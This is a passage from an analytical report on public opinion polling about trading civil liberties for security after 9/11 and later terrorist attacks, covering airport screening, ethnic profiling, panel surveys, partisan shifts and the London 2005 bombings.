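More than two-thirds of the flyers who had gone through the procedures said they were not bothered. Morales concludes that people found the prospect more upsetting than the experience. That may be right, but people who hated the idea could have avoided the scanners or given up flying, so the flyers with experience may have been more tolerant to begin with. Only about 115 of them had received a pat-down, so the estimate for that group is rough.

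There was little sign that people were giving up flying, however. In January 2010, 27% of frequent flyers told Gallup they were more likely than before to drive or take a train or bus to avoid the hassles of air travel. By November, during the uproar, the share had fallen to 19%.

### Screening and face recognition since 2011

Support for random searches of passengers seems to have changed little between 2011 and 2021. In AP-NORC's 2011 poll, 65% of parents with children under 18 and 55% of other adults favored random searches that included full-body scans or pat-downs. AP-NORC's *Americans warier of US government surveillance* put support for random searches, such as scans, at somewhat under six in ten in 2021. Also in 2021, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found nearly unanimous support for the most routine checks, with 97% in favor of requiring identification from all passengers and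 95% in favor of scanning their belongings.

Most Americans supported airport screening even though many travelers found it inconvenient. As air travel recovered from the pandemic, YouGov found that 59% of those who had gone through airport security in the past five years called it at least somewhat inconvenient. Yet 79% of Americans wanted airports to prioritize screening for threats over saving travelers time and money.

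The latest addition to airport screening is face recognition, which the TSA uses to confirm travelers' identities. Most of the recent polling on it comes from the U.S. Travel Association, a trade group that wants faster screening. Prevue Meetings' *Travelers Support Use of Biometrics at Airports* reported that 79% of air travelers supported biometrics, such as face scans, at TSA checkpoints. Biometric Update, covering the association's poll in 2024, reported that more than half would be more likely to support biometrics with safeguards, such as deleting the data within hours of a trip. Prevue Meetings also reported that 81% of Americans supported the TSA's use of biometrics in a 2025 travel-industry survey. WTOP's *Americans warm up to tech that scans faces at airport security* reported that one in four travelers were concerned about TSA face scans in a late-2025 Ipsos poll for the association,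 fewer than a year earlier.

The trend is probably real, but the 81% figure may be too high. Morning Consult (2025) found that registered voters' support for face recognition in general rose from 42% in 2019 to 48% in August 2025. That is far below 81%, although a question about all uses of the technology should get less support than one about airports.

Some travelers may also accept the face scans because they think they have to. The TSA lets people decline, but the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, found that 74% of the people it surveyed did not know this, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025). The group's report, *Comply To Fly?* (2025), relied on travelers' own accounts, so the figure may not hold for all passengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TSA’s faster PreCheck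 lane is expanding to more airports* (2026) reported in January that the agency would bring its face-recognition lanes to 65 airports by the spring.

### Special checks for Arabs

Unlike general airport screening, profiling burdens only a few passengers. In a Gallup poll three days after the attacks, 58% of Americans favored requiring Arabs, "including those who are U.S. citizens," to go through special, more intensive checks before boarding a plane, and 41% were opposed. The public split 49% to 49% on requiring Arabs to carry a special identity card.

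Harsher measures had much less support. In a *Newsweek* poll that Gallup cites, 32% thought the government should put Arabs in the country under special surveillance, as it had done with Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor, while 62% called it a mistake to target a nationality group. In a Pew Research Center poll, 29% favored internment camps for legal immigrants from unfriendly countries during times of tension or crisis, and 57% opposed them.

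Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to support special treatment of Arabs. *Polls say blacks tend to favor checks* (Scales, 2001) reported that 71% of black respondents in a Gallup poll favored the airport checks, compared with 57% of white respondents. Among black respondents, 64% also favored the special identity cards. In a Zogby poll, 54% of black respondents supported singling out Arab Americans for special scrutiny at check-in, while 53% of white and 63% of Hispanic respondents opposed it. Each poll had only about 1,000 respondents, so probably few were black, but both found the same pattern. John Zogby thought black respondents were saying that they had survived being profiled and that Arabs could too. The psychiatrist Alvin Poussaint attributed their support to fear.

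Most Americans sided with an airline that kept an armed Arab American Secret Service agent off a flight in December 2001. The agent said the reason was his ethnicity, while the airline said it was errors in the paperwork for his gun. In a January 2002 CBS poll that described both sides, 74% said the airline had done the right thing and 18% said it had gone too far.

### Why 82% opposed racial profiling

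Another survey that same winter seemed to show the opposite. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 82% opposed government use of racial profiling. This was the survey in which Darren Davis and Brian Silver tested how easily arguments moved people. Silver said opposition was much higher than they had expected.

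The question was about police stops and detention, which Americans had also disliked before the attacks. In a late 1999 Gallup poll, 81% disapproved of police stopping motorists of certain racial or ethnic groups because they think those groups are more likely to commit certain crimes. The two questions were not identical, but the matching results suggest that 9/11 did little to make this kind of profiling more acceptable.

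Americans accepted profiling more readily at airports. In June 2004, Gallup asked the same people about profiling in three places, as Carlson reports in *Racial Profiling Seen as Pervasive, Unjust*. At airport checkpoints, 45% thought it was justified, compared with 31% for stopping motorists and 25% for questioning shoppers about theft. The 14-point difference between airports and highways explains only part of the gap between the 58% who favored special airport checks in 2001 and the at most 18% who accepted police profiling in Davis's survey.

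Much of the rest probably came from naming Arabs, whom people associated with the hijackers. When a June 2002 Fox poll asked registered voters about using "racial profiling" to screen Arab male passengers, 54% approved and 34% disapproved, so the phrase itself didn't deter most voters when the question named Arabs. The 2004 question didn't name a group, so black respondents could picture themselves as the targets. Only 32% of black respondents thought airport profiling was justified, compared with 46% of white respondents, a reversal of the 2001 pattern.

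Support for profiling looked even weaker in a July 2002 poll by the research group Public Agenda. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Still Divided on Issue of Rights vs. Security* reported that 58% supported screening passengers at random, 25% preferred screening only people on a list of suspects, and 11% preferred screening only passengers of Middle Eastern origin. The newspaper called this a dramatic shift from a year earlier. However, the poll had no option for people who wanted both random screening for everyone and extra checks for Middle Eastern passengers. A month later, 59% told Pew they would allow extra checks on passengers who appeared to be of Middle Eastern descent.

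### How long did support for profiling last?

Pollsters rarely asked about airport profiling twice in the same words. The next table has the main results, including two from Gallup's *Anti-Muslim Sentiments Fairly Commonplace* (2006) and Gallup's *Americans Back Profiling Air Travelers to Combat Terrorism*:

| Date | Poll | What people judged | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Gallup | Special checks for Arabs, including citizens | 58% |
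| August 2002 | Pew | Extra checks on passengers who appear Middle Eastern | 59% |
| July 2006 | Gallup | Special checks for Muslims, including citizens | 41% |
| 2006 | CBS | Extra checks on certain racial or ethnic groups | 49% |
| December 2006 | Pew | Same as in 2002 | 57% |
| January 2010 | Gallup | Extra checks on people who fit a terrorist profile by age, ethnicity or gender | 71% |
| January 2010 | CBS | Same as in 2006 | 51% |
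| November 2010 | CBS | Same as in 2006 | 37% |
| November 2010 | ABC/*Washington Post* | Race as part of a security profile | 40% |
| August 2021 | AP-NORC | Racial and ethnic profiling to decide who gets tougher screening | 15% |

Responses to Pew's question hardly changed in more than four years, which is the best evidence that support lasted. Gallup's 17-point drop between 2001 and 2006 is harder to interpret because Gallup replaced "Arabs" with "Muslims" in its question. Support for special identity cards fell less, from 49% to 39%. In 2006, 24% of people who knew a Muslim favored the cards, compared with 50% of those who did not.

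Pew and Gallup polls taken within five months of each other in 2006 also differed by 16 points. Pew asked about "allowing" extra checks, while Gallup asked about "requiring" them and reminded people that some of the targets would be US citizens.

The ABC poll of November 2010 shows why a vague question can get such a large majority. In that poll, 70% favored profiling passengers with "available information." When asked what a profile should include, 86% said behavior and 78% said travel history, but 59% opposed including race and 59% opposed including religion. The 71% that Gallup found in January may likewise have included people who were thinking mainly of other traits.

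The CBS results suggest that support for profiling rose and fell with the news. It was 51% just after the attempted bombing on Christmas Day and 37% ten months later, a drop far too large to be explained by sampling error. Support for scanners did not fall between the same two polls. None of these pollsters has data on support for airport profiling from before 9/11, so it's impossible to calculate how long it took for half of any increase after the attacks to fade.

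A sizable minority still favored treating Muslims differently. The Bridge Initiative's *The Super Survey* (2018), a Georgetown University review of polls, found that a quarter or more of Americans approved of measures such as profiling, monitoring, internment or special identity cards for Muslims. AP-NORC's 15% in 2021 is lower, perhaps because its question named no group and its polls have offered a neutral answer. Well over three times as many people in that survey supported random searches.

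## Who changed their minds, and why?

The best evidence on who changed their minds about liberty and security is a panel survey by Darren Davis and Brian Silver of Michigan State University, who interviewed some of the same Americans up to three times between 2001 and 2004. Many of them changed their answers, but in both directions, and the totals hardly shifted. Trust in the government is the best-supported reason for the changes, though it explains only part of the national trend.

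The first wave was Davis and Silver's survey from the winter of 2001–2002, in which they also tested how easily arguments moved people. They interviewed 679 of its 1,448 respondents again in the first half of 2003 and 349 a third time in the second half of 2004. Some tables in Davis's book about the survey wrongly date the second wave to 2002 and the third to 2003. beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* places the second wave between January and May 2003, and the archived data set, which Davis and Silver describe in *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, runs to 2004.

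Each trade-off question offered one position that favored security and one that favored liberty, with no middle option. Davis calculated the percentage of questions on which each person chose liberty. In the first wave, the average was about 59%.

### Threat and trust in 2001

People who thought the country was in danger were less protective of liberties. Those who were very concerned about another attack took the liberties side 53% of the time, compared with 69% for those who were not very concerned. Trust in the federal government made a similar difference. The most trusting people took the liberties side 50% of the time, compared with 63% for those who mostly distrusted the government.

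Davis used a regression to separate these influences, estimating the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Each step up the four-point scale of concern about the country lowered support for liberties by almost 5 points. Greater trust, stronger national pride, conservative views and older age were also associated with lower support. Worry about personal dangers, such as flying or opening the mail, made no clear difference once the regression accounted for concern about the country.

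That last result may help explain why willingness to give up liberties outlasted personal fear in the national polls. Personal worry dropped within weeks of its October 2001 peak, but concern about another attack on the country (sociotropic threat) did not. In the first wave, 85% were at least somewhat concerned, and in 2004, 80% of the remaining panel members still were.

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, report that threat and trust also interact. By their account, people with little trust in the government were unwilling to trade away liberties however threatened they felt, so fear mattered most among people who trusted the government. The regression in Davis's later book, which uses the same survey, doesn't support this. The interaction term was small and not statistically significant, and the model still explained only 20% of the variation in people's answers.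 It is safer to conclude that threat and trust were each associated with less support for liberties, and to leave open whether one strengthened the other.

Michigan State University reported that people with little trust in local law enforcement were among the least willing to give up rights. Silver thought the strong opposition to racial profiling might be the reason.

### Why African Americans were more protective of liberties

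Black respondents chose civil liberties over security 67% of the time, compared with 58% for white respondents and 54% for Latinos. The gap between Black and white respondents was still about 8 points after Davis accounted for differences in threat, trust, ideology, education and age. The survey included extra Black and Latino respondents, so the result for Black Americans is based on more than 300 interviews. The Latino figure is less reliable because it comes from about 150 people and the first wave of interviews was only in English.

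Davis and Silver suggest that the gap reflects Black Americans' long commitment to the struggle for civil rights. Davis adds that in a national crisis, Black Americans may see a danger from their own government as well as from terrorists. The first survey wave offers some support for this. Trust in the federal government rose with perceived threat among white respondents but fell among Black respondents. Even so, Black respondents were somewhat more willing to give up liberties as their concern about terrorism rose.

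These results seem to conflict with September 2001 polls in which Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to favor special airport checks for Arabs. But those checks would not have targeted Black Americans. On surveillance in general, *Democracy and Homeland Security* cites Davis and Silver's study and a second study from 2004, by O'Brien and Rothstein, as evidence that Black Americans were less supportive than white Americans of wider government powers.

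When Davis also took party into account, the gap among newly interviewed people was about 6 points in the first wave but only 2 to 4 points in 2003 and 2004, too small to be statistically significant.

### Steady totals, changing individuals

On seven of the nine questions, the share on the liberties side in 2004 was within 4 points of the share in the first wave. The two exceptions both moved toward liberties:

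| Share on the liberties side | First wave, 2001–2002 | Panel, 2003 | Panel, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trade-off | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| National identity cards | 46% | 42% | 42% |
| Wiretapping | 65% | 61% | 67% |
| Indefinite detention of noncitizens | 51% | 57% | 61% |
| Teachers' right to criticize US policy | 38% | 50% | 53% |

Individual opinions were far less steady. Davis sorted people into five groups, from strongly pro-security to strongly pro-liberties, and compared their positions in the first two waves. About 41% stayed in the same group, about a third moved toward security, and about a quarter moved toward liberties.

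Some of this movement is noise. Each person's score is based on nine questions, so changing one answer moves it by 11 points, and each group was only about 20 points wide. Davis found that people with strong views on either side tended to become more moderate by the next interview. Some probably did reconsider, but anyone whose first answers were extreme partly by chance would look more moderate the second time. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how firmly people held their views, and the group changes probably exaggerate how many people changed their minds.

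Davis concluded that Americans became more protective of liberties over time. The sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza disagree with Davis about what that means, arguing in *Whose Rights?*, their 2013 book on counterterrorism opinion, that people can support rights in principle and still favor policies that restrict them. Both claims can be true because the survey questions differed. Davis's questions gave the case for liberty as one of two answers, while most of Brooks and Manza's named a measure and asked whether people supported it.

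### The people who left the panel

By 2004 the panel had lost about three-quarters of its original members, mostly because the interviewers couldn't find them. Those who left after the second wave were younger than those who stayed (46 on average, against 53), less educated, more conservative, more worried about terrorism, and more often Black or Latino. Their support for liberties averaged 56%, compared with 59% for those who stayed, a difference that could be due to chance.

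Davis and Silver also interviewed new people in each later wave, so they could check the panel for distortion. In 2003 the panel and the new sample were within 4 points of each other on every liberties question. In 2004 they were mostly close, but 36% of the new respondents trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 46% of the remaining panel. The panel therefore probably understates how much trust the country had lost by then.

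The general trade-off question also shows a large gap in 2004, when 54% of the panel and 42% of the new sample sided with liberties. But the reported significance test result is far too weak for a 12-point difference between samples of that size, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

### Was it trust or threat that changed people's minds?

The panel's main advantage is that it can match a change in one attitude with a change in another. Between 2003 and 2004, people who came to trust the government less also became more protective of liberties. Changes in how threatened people thought the country was did not reliably predict changes in their views on liberties over that period. Between the first two waves, neither changes in trust nor changes in perceived threat reliably predicted changes in those views, although people who had trusted the government more at the start tended to move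 toward security.

Davis takes this as evidence that trust mattered much more than threat. The evidence that trust mattered is strong, but the evidence that it mattered more than threat is weaker. Each one-step rise in trust went with a 2.4-point drop in support for liberties, and each one-step rise in threat went with a 2.1-point drop. These estimates are close, but the one for threat was twice as uncertain, since the calculation included only 275 people. The scales also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The panel also doesn't show which change came first. People may have lost trust in the government because they came to dislike wiretapping.

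In March 2001, about 30% of Americans trusted the federal government always or most of the time. Pew Research Center found 60% in October 2001, the highest level in three decades. In polls that Davis collected, the share had fallen to 49% by December. If those polls are comparable, the increase was shrinking at a rate that would halve it about every three months. By 2005 Pew found 31%, about the same as before the attacks, and in April 2021 it found 24%.

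Loss of trust fits the first few years of the decline in willingness to give up liberties, but it can't explain the plateau that followed. In July 2005, with trust back at its old level, 40% of Americans still thought the average person would have to give up some liberties, 11 points more than in 1997. Lasting concern about another attack is a more plausible explanation. Threat may have kept willingness above its baseline while falling trust brought it down from its peak. This is an inference from several different surveys, though, and in the panel the correlation between threat and opinion weakened from −0.24 in the first wave to −0.22 in 2003 and −0.13 in 2004.

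The belief that the new laws had failed was not why people turned against them. In 2003, 62% said the Patriot Act would increase their security against terrorists, and 58% still said so in 2004. Over the same period, the share who thought it would reduce their civil liberties rose from 40% to 46%.

### Democrats left first, Republicans later

For a few months after the attacks, party made less difference than usual. In late September 2001, 78% of Democrats and 96% of Republicans approved of President Bush's performance. By September 2004, Democratic approval in ABC News and *Washington Post* polling had fallen below 20%, while Republican approval was still above 85%.

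The share of Democrats who told Pew Research Center it would be necessary to give up liberties fell from 52% in January 2002 to 48% that June and 39% in August 2003. Among Republicans, it fell from 60% to 56% and then 54%. The gap between the parties grew from 8 points to 15.

Davis and Silver's surveys also show the parties moving apart, but in a different order. The figures are the average share of questions on which each group took the liberties side:

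| | 2001–2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Republicans | 51% | 43% | 49% |
| Independents | 63% | 62% | 68% |
| Strong Democrats | 64% | 63% | 72% |

In Davis and Silver's surveys, the partisan gap first widened because strong Republicans moved toward security, during months that included the invasion of Iraq. Strong Democrats moved toward civil liberties only afterward. Pew asked whether giving up some liberties would be necessary, while Davis and Silver asked about particular sacrifices, so Democrats may have rejected the general idea before they changed their minds about specific powers.

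The partisan gap also varied by policy. In Pew's August 2003 survey, 72% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats supported holding terrorism suspects without trial, but the parties barely differed on identity cards.

Republicans' support fell much later. In *Americans less positive about civil liberties*, Kinnard and Swanson (2021) report that the share of Republicans who told AP-NORC it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism fell from 69% in 2011 to 62% in 2015 and 46% in 2021. In 2021, 53% said it was never necessary. A majority of Democrats still said it was sometimes necessary, much as before.

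The national figure fell 10 points, from 64% to 54%. If Republicans were about two-fifths of the public, their 23-point drop alone would account for about 9 of those points. AP-NORC's switch from telephone interviews to a panel may have affected the trend, but it is not obvious why that would change Republicans' answers and not Democrats'.

### Does support depend on who governs?

One explanation for this pattern is that people accept security powers when their own party holds them and object when the other party does. Democrats became less willing to trade liberty for security under Bush, and Republicans' willingness fell sharply in Pew's April 2009 poll, soon after Barack Obama took office.

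The AP-NORC figures fit this explanation poorly. In 2011 and 2015, while Obama was president, Republicans were more willing than the public as a whole to sacrifice rights. Most of the decline in their willingness came between 2015 and August 2021, which covered Donald Trump's first presidency and the start of Joe Biden's, and no reading in between shows when it happened. IVN, a political news site, notes that concern was nearly bipartisan in 2013, when Americans became more worried about lost liberties than about protection, so the parties did not simply trade places that year.

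Brooks and Manza, in *Whose Rights?*, tested the explanation more directly with national telephone surveys in 2007, 2009 and 2010, before and after Obama took office. They asked about nine policies at least twice, including the Patriot Act, indefinite detention and waterboarding. Overall support changed significantly only for extra airport checks for Muslims, where it fell. Republicans did not turn against the policies when Obama inherited them.

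A few smaller shifts looked partisan. Liberals became more supportive of the Patriot Act between 2007 and 2010, as enforcement passed to a Democratic administration. But this result barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Brooks and Manza ran more than 100 tests on separate groups, so several would have looked significant by chance.

Their surveys are good evidence that a new president did not quickly change who supported existing policies. They are weaker evidence of how the parties first moved apart, because that split had happened by 2004. Control of the White House plausibly affects how people answer broad questions about sacrifice more than how they view particular measures. A wider loss of faith in government would also fit the later Republican decline. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of all Americans who thought the government did a good job of protecting freedom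 of speech fell from 71% in 2011 to 45% in 2021.

### Experiments with threats and targets

Brooks and Manza also ran split-sample experiments to see what would change people's answers on the spot. They scored support from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support, so the figures below are averages and not percentages:

| Policy | Comparison version | Changed version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
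| Extra airport checks on people who had traveled to the Middle East | 0.67 | 0.77 | Reminder of the attempted bombing of a Detroit flight in 2009 |
| Same | 0.67 | 0.81 | Respondents imagined that an attack had just happened |
| All steps necessary, even if they violate foreigners' rights | 0.57 | 0.66 | Reminder of plots in 2009 |
| All steps necessary, even if they violate Americans' rights | 0.50 | 0.57 | Reminder of plots in 2009 |
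| Military courts for American terrorism suspects | 0.60 | 0.79 | Suspects were foreigners |
| Monitoring Americans' phone calls, banking and e-mail | 0.16 | 0.32 | Targets were of Middle Eastern background |
| Same | 0.16 | 0.38 | Mention of the 2008 surveillance law |
| Torture of an American suspect to prevent an attack | 0.37 | 0.35 | Reminder of plots in 2009 |

Nearly a decade after the attacks, a one-sentence reminder of terrorism raised support for the airport checks and for violating rights. Brooks and Manza were surprised that the reminders still worked so well in 2010, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *What Do Americans Think About Counterterrorism Policies?*, which excerpts the book. A reminder about an imagined attack had about the same effect as one about a real plot. On the question about violating rights, the reminder had less effect on better-educated people.

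These results are consistent with the panel, in which changes in threat did not predict changes in opinion. An experiment measures a reaction within minutes, while more than a year passed between the panel's interviews. A reminder can raise support briefly, and the effect can be gone by the next interview. The experiments therefore can't show how long a new attack would raise support.

On the rights question, the targets' citizenship mattered about as much as the reminders did, and on military courts it mattered more. This fits the earlier finding that people accept burdens on others more readily than on themselves. Ethnicity had a less consistent effect. Describing the targets as people of Middle Eastern background doubled the score for monitoring but did not significantly change support for trying American citizens in military courts. None of the changes Brooks and Manza made had much effect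 on views on torture.

Support for monitoring more than doubled when the question mentioned the 2008 law that included Section 702. This was the largest effect, and it was strongest among people who already felt threatened by terrorism. Many Americans had wanted Congress to authorize such surveillance, so learning that it had done so may have reassured them. Approval of waterboarding, by contrast, averaged 0.44 whether or not respondents heard that President Obama had issued an order against it.

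## Did other attacks and emergencies follow the same path?

Other attacks and emergencies followed the same path only in part. Fear usually rose within days of a later attack and then receded, as it had in 2001, and opinion about giving up liberties moved separately from it. But no later attack is known to have raised Americans' general willingness to trade liberty for security by close to the 26 points recorded in September 2001. Attention to terrorism also faded faster than it had after 9/11, often within a month or two. The best evidence that a smaller attack can shift opinion on liberties for months comes from Britain.

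### Oklahoma City, 1995

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. A week later the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and Pew repeated the question in the same words in March 1996. Pew Research Center's *More Say Iraq War Hurts Fight Against Terrorism* (2005) shows that the share who said yes fell from 49% to 30%. Excluding the undecided, it fell from 53% to 32%.

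No poll result is available from before the bombing, so the best substitute for a baseline is Pew's 29% from April 1997. The excess over that baseline fell from 20 points to 1 in eleven months, which implies a half-life of about two and a half months. Even if sampling error hid a true excess of 5 points in March 1996, the half-life was under six months. The excess after 9/11 faded more slowly, with 20 of the original 26 points remaining after nine months.

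Some of the drop may come from the change of pollster. In the week of 9/11 the *Los Angeles Times* got 61% on this question and Pew got 55%. If the newspaper's polls also ran 6 points high in 1995, the real fall was 13 points instead of 19, but willingness still ended up at about its 1997 level.

Worry faded more slowly than willingness to trade liberty for security. Gallup found that 42% worried about becoming victims just after the Oklahoma City bombing and 35% did a year later. Compared with a baseline of 24% from April 2000, more than half of the excess worry remained when the excess willingness had almost gone. After 9/11, willingness outlasted worry. Gallup mentioned the Oklahoma City bombing in its question both times, which may have kept the second figure higher.

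Two other questions from those years showed no decline. When the *Los Angeles Times* asked people if they would be willing to give up some liberties if necessary, 57% of those with an opinion said yes in April 1995 and 58% in August 1996. In Gallup polls, support for more government surveillance of citizens rose from 38% in April 1995 to 47% in July 1996. The August poll came soon after the crash of TWA Flight 800 and the bombing at the Atlanta Olympics. Willingness may have faded by the spring of 1996 and returned after the crash and bombing, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

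Congress also moved more slowly in the 1990s. Gabriel Rubin, who studied why some governments curb liberties after attacks and others don't, points out that President Clinton did not sign a major counterterrorism law until a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, while the Patriot Act became law about six weeks after 9/11. By the time Clinton signed, most Americans no longer thought they would have to give up any liberties.

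### London in July 2005

For most attacks, the last poll beforehand was taken months or years earlier, and much else may have changed in between. A better comparison, which researchers call a natural experiment, is possible when an attack happens to fall in the middle of a long survey, so that some people are interviewed just before it and others just after. If the date of an interview is unrelated to a person's opinions, any difference between the two groups should come from the attack.

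One such case was the London bombings of 7 July 2005, in which four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus. Interviews for the British Social Attitudes Survey ran from 31 May to 24 November that year. Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021), in *Wait and see?*, used them to track support for eight counterterrorism measures, which they combined into two indexes. The privacy index covered compulsory identity cards, surveillance of suspects' phones and mail, and bans on certain protests and speakers. The procedural index covered detention for more than a week without charge, trial without a jury, electronic tagging and torture.

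The table gives the change in each index compared with people interviewed before the bombings. Respondents' scores typically varied from the average by about 1.3 or 1.4 points (one standard deviation).

| Date of interview | Support for limits on privacy and expression | Support for limits on suspects' rights |
|---|---|---|
| 8–14 July | +0.22 (could be chance) | +0.24 (could be chance) |
| 15 July–6 August | +0.58 | +0.68 |
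| 7 August–24 November | +0.61 | +0.44 |

Support for the measures did not clearly rise until the second week. It then rose by roughly 40% of a standard deviation and stayed up until the survey ended. Over the whole period, support rose most for identity cards, by about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Support for torturing suspects rose almost as much, though from a very low level.

In the first week, people were already far more likely to expect another major attack and to say they were concerned about the threat. Epifanio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the public took a wait-and-see attitude and did not demand harsh measures out of panic.

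The evidence for the first week is weak, however. The comparison used about 240 people, only about 90 of whom answered after the bombings, so the true change in the privacy index could have been anywhere from slightly negative to nearly as large as the later rise. The difference between the first week and the following weeks was statistically significant, so some delay is likely, but opinion may still have changed in the first week. *Wait and See?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2023), the published version of the paper, reports "little change" in that week, whereas the draft reported none.

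The rise came from less educated people and those who had not voted for the governing Labour Party, while the answers of graduates and Labour voters barely changed. Prime Minister Tony Blair announced twelve counterterrorism measures on 5 August, but this had no visible effect on the answers. Epifanio and colleagues think the press was more influential. They collected more than 15,000 newspaper articles and found that coverage in the first week described the bombings, while later articles discussed the police, the suspects and new laws. The timing fits their explanation, but the survey had too few newspaper readers to test whether reading the coverage changed anyone's mind.

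In the United States, Pew's measure of support for giving up liberties was already far above its baseline within a week of the 2001 attacks. It was still up in January 2002, and British support for the measures was likewise still up after four months. The British survey ended then, so it can't show whether British support later fell, as American support did.

The increased support did not extend to every measure. In November 2005, only four months after the London bombings, the House of Commons rejected a plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge.

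### How long fear lasted in Britain

Deadlier attacks seem to leave longer-lasting fear. The British Election Study ran monthly internet surveys of about 1,300 people between 2004 and 2014, a period that included three fatal attacks and three foiled airliner plots. The share of respondents who said the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52% before the fatal attacks to more than 75% in the first few days afterward.

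After London, this perception and negative feelings such as anger and unease stayed high for the four months that researchers tracked them. The other two attacks were the failed car bombing of Glasgow airport in 2007, in which only an attacker died, and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. People at first reacted to these about as strongly as they had to London, but the reaction weakened within a month and had nearly disappeared by the end of the fourth month.

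The foiled plots of August 2006, December 2009 and October 2010 raised perceived risk less than the fatal attacks did. The increase was about 40% smaller in the first week and only about a quarter as large over the rest of the month, after which it disappeared.

The size of the attack may plausibly explain these differences, and so may the amount of news coverage, which lasted longest after London. Three fatal attacks are too few to separate the two explanations. According to The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, each natural experiment is a case study of one moment, and its results may not apply elsewhere.

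*The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022) found even shorter effects across many attacks, using surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017. It compared people who had just lived through a successful attack with those who had just lived through a failed one, on the reasoning that luck often decides which attacks succeed. Life satisfaction dropped by about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale and recovered in less than two weeks. Opinions of the government, other institutions and immigrants did not change.

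This result doesn't contradict the London one, because the surveys did not ask about civil liberties. The researchers also counted a bombing as successful if the bomb went off, so their average includes many attacks far smaller than London's.

### What hundreds of studies found on average

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* is a meta-analysis of 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. It averaged the studies' results after converting them all to correlation coefficients, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

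Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, 0.131 with a shift toward conservative views, and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders. Among the conservative views, support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties had one of the strongest correlations, at 0.164. Even that is weak, since differences in exposure to terrorism, or in feelings about it, would account for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

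Even these averages probably overstate the effect of an attack. Many of the studies asked people how threatened they felt and what policies they favored. The answers were correlated, but that doesn't show that an attack changed anyone's views. In studies that compared people exposed to a particular attack with people who weren't, the average for conservative views was only 0.072.

The meta-analysis also found that attacks by Islamists were more strongly linked to conservative views (0.130) than attacks by others (0.076). This fits the quick fading after Oklahoma City, although few studies covered attacks by others. The rally behind leaders was largely a product of 9/11, with an average correlation of 0.224 in studies of those attacks and 0.061 in the rest. Only 7% of the studies followed opinion over time, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on how long any effect lasts.

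### Americans and the attacks after 9/11

Later attacks pushed terrorism back up the list of the country's most important problems, but never to the level of 2001 and rarely for long. The next table combines Gallup's readings with figures from Riffkin (2015), in *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem*, and, for June 2005, from Los Angeles Times' *After Flagging Support, a Second Wind for Bush*:

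| Event | Before | Highest afterward | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | under 0.5% | 46% | 19% (September 2002) |
| London, July 2005 | 9% | 17% | 11% (September 2006) |
| Attempted airliner bombing, December 2009 | 3% | 8% | 4% or less (from February 2010) |
| Boston Marathon, April 2013 | 4% or less | 4% or less | |
| Paris and San Bernardino, late 2015 | 3% | 16% | 9% (January 2016), 4% (June 2016) |

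The attacks of late 2015 show the rate of decline most clearly. Islamic State gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November, and a married couple killed 14 in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December. Gallup's measure rose from 3% in November to 16% in December, then fell to 9% in January, so about half the increase disappeared within a month or so. After 9/11, the same measure took eight or nine months to lose half its increase.

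Personal worry responded less consistently. After the London bombings, Gallup's measure of worry rose from 38% to 47%, and the share who expected terrorism in the United States within weeks rose from 35% to 55%. But in an AP-Ipsos poll reported by Fox News, fewer than four in ten worried that they or their families could become victims, the same as a year earlier. *Prior to Bomb Scare, Worry About Terrorism at 39% in U.S.* (Mendes, 2009) put worry at 39% two weeks before the attempted bombing, a level already typical of the years since 2001.

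In December 2015 Gallup found 51% worried about terrorism, the highest level since the weeks after 9/11. The figure was already 49% in June, so nearly all of the increase came before the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. The rise of the Islamic State is a likely reason. The increase shows that fear could climb above its plateau without a major attack on American soil.

### Did willingness to give up liberties rise again?

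Answers to the trade-off questions changed little, if at all. A week after the London bombings, 40% of Americans told Pew it was necessary to give up some liberties, compared with 38% a year before. In September 2006, a month after British police broke up a plot to bomb transatlantic airliners, the figure was 43%, and by the following January it was back at 40%. These changes are within sampling error.

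Fox's question produced a higher figure but no clearer sign of a surge. Fox News' *7/29/05 FOX Poll* (2005) found 64% willing to give up some personal freedom, the same share as in June 2002. An executive of the polling firm said the change since 9/11 "may even be permanent," but the share was lower within a year. The Boston bombing in 2013 may have raised willingness somewhat, but Fox had no reading from just before it for comparison. The attack did not restore the old majority.

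Willingness to trade freedom for security showed no sign of a surge in 2015 either. In a mid-December AP-NORC poll, 54% thought it could be necessary to sacrifice freedoms, down from 64% in 2011 and the same as in 2021. Yet the share with a great deal of concern that they or a relative could become victims had doubled since 2013, from 10% to 20%. As in late 2001, fear and support for the trade-off in principle did not move together, but this time fear rose without a rise in willingness.

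Support for named measures held up better. Two weeks after London, Gallup repeated six questions from September 2001:

| Share in favor | September 2001 | July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors at offices and public places | 86% | 81% |
| Showing identification to enter them | 77% | 70% |
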